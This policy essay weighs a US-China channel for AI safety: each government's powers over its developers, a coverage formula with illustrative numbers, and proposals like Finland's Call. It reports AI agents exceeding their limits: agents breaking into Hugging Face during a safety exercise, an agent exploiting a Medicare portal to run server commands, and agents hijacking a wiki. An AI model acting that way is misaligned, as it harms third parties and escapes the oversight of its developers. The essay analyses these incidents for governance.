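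Supporters also say that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. In July Nvidia and partners including Microsoft and IBM founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open security tools, which security teams can inspect and run on their own computers. AISI adds that some safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights.

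Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks these benefits are overstated. He told The Next Web that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot, and that developers should not open-source dangerous capabilities. The Firefox result supports his point about speed. Hugging Face is also an AI company with skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

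Developers can give defenders some of the benefit without publishing everything. Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for vulnerabilities in code, and the latest Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot models combine better defensive skills with weaker offensive ones. But the two sets of skills overlap, so a model that finds a flaw for a hospital's engineers can also find it for a criminal, who may exploit it before the hospital repairs it.

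## Whether the two governments control their own AI developers

Private companies would have to carry out any agreement between Washington and Beijing to hold back a dangerous model, so the frontier-duopoly argument assumes that each government can make its own companies comply. Its supporters rarely state this assumption, perhaps because it seems obvious that such powerful governments can give orders to a firm in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Both governments gave AI companies orders in 2026, but mostly about exports and public services. Neither has shown that it would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

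### What Washington can order

The strongest American power comes from export law, which lets Washington restrict a model that is already on sale. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used ordinary export regulations to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, without a new law from Congress. Officials feared that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could "jailbreak" the model, or get round its refusals, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

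Export law controls who may receive a technology, but it gives officials little say over what a company trains, tests or sells to Americans. A criminal in the United States could therefore have kept using Fable 5. The Asia Society analysts think the ban may also have pushed foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open-source models, which the US government cannot shut off.

Washington once had broader power to demand information from AI developers. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A later president could restore the requirement, so the government is limited more by a lack of will than by a lack of legal power.

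Trump is willing to give companies orders for other purposes. On 20 November 2026 he announced penalties for firms that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What Washington only requests

The US government asks AI developers to cooperate with safety reviews rather than requiring them to. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, makes it American policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector". It directs national security agencies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to design a secret test of a model's cyber skills. The government encourages developers to hand over models that meet the test's threshold for up to 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement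 last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had earlier dismantled.

Secrecy protects information about American cyber operations, since a published threshold would hint to rivals at what the agencies consider dangerous. But secrecy also makes the process hard to judge. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). American officials could hardly compare methods with Beijing if their own public had not seen them.

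CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI under voluntary agreements, but it cannot license a model or block its release. Anthropic itself decided to limit Claude Mythos to trusted partners and, in June, to add another 150 organisations.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight:

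- Each company monitors its models during training and use, for example for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks whether that monitoring works.
- Independent outside auditors make their own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports from the team and the auditors.

The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, and the Accord gives Washington no legal right to see them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding", and its signatories left open turning the measures into law later.

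On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models in "critical areas". By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim to" hold the first meeting of its board committee. Nobody has yet fully defined the critical areas, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, so an auditor hired in December may start work before the scope of the audit is settled.

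The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the force's task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI. The force also presses the companies on safety, and it would have to explain any slowdown that resulted.

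### After the November elections

Until November, Trump had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China win. At the Shenzhen summit he still opposed global rules, but the next day he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them.

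Democrats had meanwhile won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Safety bills are likely to gain momentum, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

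Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which leaves them 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Some Republicans might join them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring developers to follow a risk management framework, and for "kill switches" that could shut a system down.

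Until Congress acts, state laws set the minimum standards that companies must meet. The National Law Review lists those of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But states cannot negotiate with China, and the federal government can use these reports in an international channel only if someone passes them on in time.

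The elections could also make Beijing trust American promises less. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump has less room to deliver on them than before. This applies most to concessions on chips, which Congress could block. The new majority wants to go further on safety than Trump does, so it would probably help him keep a promise to regulate American developers.

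### What Beijing can order

China has binding rules for AI developers, while the United States makes requests of them, but China's rules apply mainly to AI services for the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that a company offering a generative AI service to people in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. After launch, he said, it must police content, protect users and label what the AI generates, and regulators can inspect the service's training data and algorithms.

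Chinese regulators can hold up a chatbot before its public release, which no American agency can do. This power is weaker when there is no public service. Zhao says publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing one. The same doubt seems to apply to a model a company uses only in its own laboratory, where a new capability first appears.

China relies mostly on guidance to address AI models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers these cases in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, where it asks developers to check safety during training. Developers are not legally required to follow the framework, and it does not give independent evaluators a right to ongoing access to the training.

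Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside American laboratories with the same access as employees, and that a model showing a specified dangerous ability trigger a checkpoint. American law does not require this. Chinese officials can look at the data before a launch, and CAISI can test a finished model if the company agrees, but no outsider in either country can require a company to let them observe a model during training.

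Beijing has informal ways to press AI companies. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba held back capabilities or weights soon after the Commerce Ministry published its draft export list in October 2026. But Beijing can punish a company more easily than it can find out what the company's model can do. The Asia Society analysts find that no Chinese body has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several of its members do. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they cannot direct the security services, the army or the economic planners.

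The analysts call this an "expertise-authority gap" and see it in Washington too. CAISI has expertise in the models but no authority over them. The National Security Agency has great influence but is not built to test models. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks, though his department has traditionally played a small part in AI policy.

### A company that loses control of its own system

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026. The company had failed to control its own software, which is a different kind of failure from refusing an order from Washington.

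A government that cannot direct a company needs laws, inspectors and penalties to make it comply. These do not directly help when the company is willing to comply but its AI system does something else. Officials can require better monitoring and stronger barriers around tests, but ordering an agent to stay inside a barrier will not work once it has found a way through. An agreement between Washington and Beijing can therefore fail even if both governments and all their companies intend to keep it.

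Rules that apply at release come too late to prevent this kind of accident, because companies test agents before they sell them. The 30-day review in Trump's June order and China's registration of public services both have this weakness. The Accord comes closer to preventing such accidents, because the companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". However, the companies will design and judge those controls themselves.

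If the two governments agreed to keep AI agents capable of attacks off the open internet, and a software failure let one escape from an American company, Beijing might mistake the accident for cheating and stop complying. The agreement would then collapse even though neither government had broken it.

### What each function of a channel demands

The four functions of a channel require very different powers over developers.

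| Function | What developers must do | American power | Chinese power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | report serious incidents quickly | requests, and duties under some state laws | inspection of public services, with internal tests less clear |
| Comparing safety tests | share models or test results | voluntary testing | security assessments before a public launch |
| Keeping capability from non-state actors | refuse some customers and withhold some weights | export limits on foreign users | rules for public services and a draft export list |
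| Limits on development | stop a training run or never start it | no law made for the purpose | guidance only |

An alert requires the least of the governments. Washington could warn Beijing tomorrow if an American company reported an incident, and no developer would have to stop work. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request, though, and a company whose AI agents had falsified the logs might detect the problem late or mistake it for an ordinary intrusion.

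A company also has reasons to delay reporting an incident, since the report could lead to lawsuits and a lower share price. A legal duty with a fixed deadline would counter that pressure, especially if it protected the company's information from competitors. Zhao lists incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups among the most practical topics for starting the dialogue.

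The Straits Times reported, based on Bessent's account, that the Shenzhen understanding calls for a human to be involved in any major military operation. Neither government needs power over AI developers to carry this out, because each president commands the armed forces that would have to follow the rule.

Limits on development would require the most government control. An official would have to know that a company planned a training run, judge the model's danger before it existed, and order the company to stop while a foreign rival carried on. The company might sue, and its investors would lose money. The American administration shows no sign of wanting this power. Vice President JD Vance would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In China, the ministries that might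 restrain a company are also responsible for helping it catch up.

### Whether talks can create the missing powers

Supporters of a channel can accept all this and reply that governments build powers when they need them. The Asia Society analysts hope the dialogue will push both countries to create proper institutions at home. If American officials want to compare test results, for example, Beijing has to decide which institute speaks for China, and the analysts think this could concentrate testing in a few stronger members of CnAISDA. An incident line creates a similar need, because a government has to receive reports from its developers before it can pass them on.

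Talks might also weaken Trump's main objection to regulation, since Chinese companies would face the same rules. He announced his "joint guardrails" straight after meeting Xi, which fits this explanation. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that he was responding to voters. His party had just lost an election in which 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

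The 2024 Geneva meeting gave neither government new powers over its developers, and the channel did not continue after the US administration changed. The Asia Society analysts blame the channel's failure on its staff, who were diplomats and White House officials with neither technical expertise nor authority over models. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, from the same period, required nothing of any company.

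The talks also contributed little to the powers that appeared in 2026. Trump signed his June order less than a month after his summit in Beijing, but officials had been drafting it before the summit, and it concerned cyber threats that American models had made urgent. His November rule on renting chips was aimed at China. A domestic standards committee has been developing the Chinese framework since 2024.

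Beijing also has reason to suspect American proposals for restraint. Amodei called for a slowdown, but also for measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Asked about this in September, a foreign ministry spokesman said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global governance. Chinese officials who want stronger oversight at home could find it harder to argue for a rule that looks like an American plan to keep China behind.

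How much talks can help depends on why a government lacks the power to control its AI developers. If the main obstacle is fear of the other country, talks can remove it by making restraint mutual. If it is the companies' influence and the government's wish for growth, voters, courts and domestic accidents will probably matter more than the other government can. The American evidence from 2026 mostly supports the second explanation, though Trump's remark about guardrails leaves the first possible.

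Time is a problem in either case. The Asia Society analysts expect the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce a working arrangement, while open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by about four to seven months. A law requiring companies to report incidents could come sooner, since Democrats in Congress already want one. American negotiators could then offer Beijing more reliable information than companies disclose voluntarily.

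## Which catastrophic risks a two-country channel covers

Even if American and Chinese firms build nearly all frontier models, the two governments may be able to prevent only part of the harm from AI. A simple formula has separate terms for concentration (the two countries' share of developers and chips) and control (the share of the harm their governments could prevent).

### Coverage as a sum

Each kind of risk gets three numbers:

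- w is the risk's share of all catastrophic AI risk, so the values of w add up to 1.
- r is the share of that risk that comes from developers or chips under American or Chinese jurisdiction.
- g is the share of that portion that the two governments could prevent by acting on what they agree.

Coverage is the sum of w × r × g over all the risks. The numbers in the table are invented because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

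| Risk | w | r | g | w × r × g | The same with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Misuse of open-weight models by non-state actors | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| State misuse and military crisis | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.37 | 0.42 |

In this example the two governments could prevent 37% of the risk. If every developer and chip in the world were under American or Chinese jurisdiction, the figure would rise only to 42%. The governments' control over their own developers and chips matters much more. If they could prevent all the risk from these, the figure would be 88%.

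This is because raising the smaller factor in a product by a given amount increases the product more. Raising every g by 0.1 would add nearly 0.09 to coverage, whereas raising every r by 0.1 would add about 0.04. Someone who thinks terrorists can do enough damage with an old model from any country would choose a much lower r for misuse. If that r were 0.3, total coverage would fall to 0.30, and concentration would limit coverage of misuse as much as control does.

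People also disagree about which risks are largest, so the weights deserve a test of their own.

| Largest risk | w for loss of control | w for misuse | w for state misuse and crisis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Misuse by non-state actors | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| State misuse and crisis | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Coverage stays below half whatever the weights, because it is a weighted average of r × g for the three risks, and the highest of those products, for loss of control, is 0.475. To cover half the risk with the original weights, the governments would need a g of about 0.68 for loss of control and for state misuse and crisis, and 0.41 for misuse by non-state actors. Supporters of the argument who say the channel covers "most" of the risk have to defend values of g like these.

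### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the two governments reach an agreement and keep it. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected figure drops from 37% to about 12%. Coverage also includes harm that Washington or Beijing could have prevented alone, so it overstates what the channel adds.

A delay is hard to include in the sum because g has to be a single number. Holding back a capability for the few months by which followers trail the leaders could be worth a great deal to a software company and very little to a health ministry. The sum also assumes that nobody outside the agreement replaces what the agreement removes, which the theory of small groups gives reason to doubt.

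The risks also overlap. Officials might mistake damage from an escaped AI agent for an attack, and an alert that cleared up the misunderstanding would then reduce the risks of both loss of control and military crisis.

Finally, a catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, but r includes only the developers and the chips. An attack with an engineered pathogen requires advice from a model or an expert, genetic material and a laboratory. A company that refuses to sell the genetic material can stop the attack as surely as a developer that refuses to publish the model. So people who don't build AI hold much of the power to prevent harm.

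### Loss of control and the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of Medicare's statistics portal through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file.

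The harm was slight. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive". Australia closed the portal, which researchers and academics used, and moved the data to more secure systems. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

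The news travelled slowly, and it took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

- For about 54 days OpenAI did not know. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- For another 29 days OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
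- For nine more days the news stayed lower down in the government. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and cybersecurity staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company would now immediately notify those affected, even when it had only partial information, and would support laws requiring such reports.

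A legal deadline would have solved only part of the problem. The 48-hour reporting rule that House Democrats have requested would have saved about 27 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which the company found only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face had led it to review past incidents. Australia could have saved some of the last nine days itself, for example by giving foreign developers an emergency contact.

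The breach came entirely from a developer under American jurisdiction, so an r of 1 would fit it. But the US–China channel would not have helped Australia, because it would carry warnings only between those two governments. Beijing had no warning to send and no power over the agent. Washington could have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely without Beijing's agreement.

Supporters of the channel can answer that it would push Washington to collect timely reports from American developers, and that Washington could also pass these reports to Canberra. That is plausible, but it depends on a decision that neither government has announced.

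The missing report would have been more serious if the breach had been worse. If the agent had disabled the system that pays Australian pharmacies, officials would have noticed within hours. But they might have blamed a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, because OpenAI had the records that could identify the agent.

Besides Australia, the victims outside the two countries included a German wiki site, which a group of OpenAI agents hijacked earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

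Chinese developers could cause similar incidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini among the models that acted outside the limits of safety tests in 2026. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight models. But China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that Beijing would withhold information about such an incident, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If so, alerts would come mostly from the United States.

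The g of 0.5 for loss of control may therefore be too high. Alerts can limit the damage from an escaped system, but preventing the escape of a much more capable one might require limits on training. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, discusses Plan A, a proposal under which the two countries would declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029. He warns that Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China. He notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he expects it to do the same with AI.

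### Biological misuse

A group that wants to make a pathogen with a model's help still has to get the genetic material. Specialised companies make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. They can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is, and many do so voluntarily. A buyer turned away by one company can try another, in a different country, that screens less carefully.

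Washington and Beijing could require every supplier on their own territory to screen. That would count towards coverage, although it is unrelated to who builds frontier models or owns the chips. People elsewhere would be much better protected if suppliers in Europe, India and the rest of the world had to meet the same standard. Laboratories matter for the same reason, because a group without its own equipment has to use someone else's laboratory or pay someone to do the work.

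DNA suppliers also have an advantage over AI developers in stopping an attack, because a developer cannot recall published weights, while a supplier has to make each new order. A screening rule that came into force a year after a dangerous model appeared would still block dangerous orders from then on. However, suppliers can only recognise sequences they know to look for, and a strong model might help someone design one that resembles nothing on their lists.

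In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments should develop common safety practices for the models themselves. They cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Beijing could press Moonshot to fix this in later models, but K2.5's weights are already public.

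By late 2026, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (those users made by modifying someone else's weights) were based on Chinese models, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Counting these derivatives as Chinese gives a high r for misuse, but the people who modified them could be in any country.

### Cyber misuse

A criminal with a strong hacking model can choose targets in any country. Software companies, national cyber agencies and the people who run the networks of hospitals, banks and power companies have to stop the attack. An agreement to hold back a model gives these defenders time to prepare, but they must do that work themselves.

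Australia's experience with the Medicare portal gives some idea of their speed. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, and OpenAI's email had described the flaw, yet the agency took five days, including a weekend, to confirm it. An agency with fewer staff and no description of the flaw would probably take far longer.

The two governments could help by telling each other about software flaws that their companies' models find. But hospitals in Chengdu, Chicago and Nairobi may all run the same software, so a warning shared only between Washington and Beijing would leave the hospitals in Nairobi exposed. Warning everyone at once is also risky, because attackers learn about the flaws from the repairs. Warnings should therefore follow a routine that quickly reaches defenders in many countries and involves the software's maker from the start.

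The United States and China each have some self-interested reason to care about the other's networks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite professors S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects like those of the COVID pandemic. The same reasoning applies to a port in Singapore or a chip factory in Taiwan, though neither Singapore nor Taiwan is part of the talks.

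### State misuse and military crisis

A government can also use AI deliberately to attack another country. To prevent this, the United States and China would have to restrain themselves. They tried that in 2015, when they agreed that neither would knowingly support cyber theft of business secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge its "intent".

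A two-country channel is best suited to a crisis between the United States and China, because the two parties who could misunderstand each other are the ones on the line. It is less certain that the line would work in a crisis. When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart through the telephone link that the two countries had set up for such moments, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Beijing had suspended several military dialogues the year before, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. So the channel may be most likely to fail when it is most needed, and judging it by how it works in calm periods would overrate it.

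Besides the United States and China, seven countries have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China affirmed the same principle in the 2024 Lima statement, which does not bind the other five nuclear-armed countries.

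India and Pakistan, for example, are neighbours, so a missile would take only minutes to arrive, and each has a strong incentive to speed up its warnings with software. Neither would need a frontier model, because a system that sorts radar signals can be small, specialised and trained on a modest number of chips. The American and Chinese lead in general-purpose models is therefore weak evidence about this risk, and even an r of 0.7 may be too high.

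Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. Other armed forces have the same motive, and a military that promises to keep slower humans in charge may worry about rivals that have made no such promise. A rule between Washington and Beijing would be harder to keep if Moscow openly rejected it.

### Two parties alone

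The case for leaving the talks to the United States and China rests on speed and secrecy. An alert about an escaped AI agent may have to arrive within minutes and reveal sensitive details. Including twenty more governments would slow the alert and raise the chance of a leak. The two countries also have disputes that concern nobody else, such as how to tell an accident from an attack.

Critics reply that such a channel leaves out the people harmed. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, says that a line between the two capitals "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". Although Australia is one of Washington's closest allies, it learned of the Medicare breach from an email in a public inbox.

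The article also questions the comparison with the Cold War hotline of 1963. That line worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but the United States and China have not defined an AI incident. A wider group would also need a definition, and two governments should find it easier to agree on one than twenty would. The complaint about victims is harder to answer, because the design gives neither power a duty towards them.

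### Two parties first, others later

Starting with two countries and adding others later would keep the advantage of speed. Kimmel recommends beginning with the most tractable topics, perhaps with a working group on one or two narrow subjects, as the two governments did for nuclear command and control in 2024. Unofficial expert meetings have already done some of the preparation. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, counts 12 such series between China and the West, and MacCarthy and Schonander mention a Brookings report this year on risks from non-state actors.

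The Tribune's article makes a strong case that India should help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the United States and China settle both terms and present them to the world as fact. The definitions can determine who gets a warning. If an incident has to affect American or Chinese national security, a breach in Canberra or Berlin would not count, and governments that join in 2029 would have to reopen a definition that the two rivals had struggled to agree on.

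Supporters could reply that a working definition is a better starting point than none, and that other governments could adopt or improve it for their own use. Much then depends on whether the two countries want others to join, and at present only Beijing speaks of a wider arrangement.

The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing now that whichever of them learns of an incident will also warn any third country whose networks it affects. This would not require admitting other countries to the channel. Each would need to provide only a phone number that someone answers at any hour.

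### A wider group from the start

On 21 September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the alternative. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the text and its first 22 signatories, who come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They make three requests:

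- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

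UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Albanese signed it about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before he told the public. His government used the breach to strengthen its case for backing the Call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026).

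The Call is a request with no legal force. It sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. None of the first signatories had a frontier model in the summer of 2026, even on a loose definition, and none has nuclear weapons, although South Africa once built them and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet ones.

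Those absences are the main objection to starting with a wide group of countries. In the invented example, a group of every country except the United States and China would have jurisdiction over developers and chips that account for only 12% of the risk. If it could prevent the same shares of the risk in its jurisdiction as the two powers could in theirs, it would cover about 5%.

The signatories have powers that this calculation leaves out. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates have some control over the supply and use of advanced chips. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and can require developers that do business there to report breaches. All the signatories have networks to defend, and all can regulate DNA suppliers and laboratories on their territory.

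A proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, relies on a similar power over sales. He wants an American standards body, funded by the AI companies, to test frontier models from any country. Testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition for selling in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis did not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. A condition on sales would also do little to control published weights, which anyone can download without buying anything. The Call's signatories would face the same difficulty if they made testing a condition for selling in their own markets.

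The harder choice is between a narrow agreement and a wide one that includes both powers. If everyone joins, r becomes 1 and coverage in the example rises from 0.37 to 0.42, provided the terms stay as strong. If bargaining among many governments weakened the terms by more than about an eighth, the wide agreement would cover less than the narrow one.

That comparison assumes that the other governments contribute only their own developers and chips. Suppose that DNA screening and faster repairs around the world raised the g for misuse from 0.3 to 0.6. The wide agreement would then cover 0.54, and its terms could be almost a third weaker before the narrow one did better. Supporters of two-party talks therefore have to claim either that other countries can do little about misuse or that including them would weaken an agreement by more than that.

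The two kinds of agreement can also coexist. The United States and China can run a military hotline without Kenya, and countries can agree on a standard for DNA orders whether or not that hotline exists. The Call remains open for other leaders to sign, and Washington and Beijing could join it while keeping their direct line.
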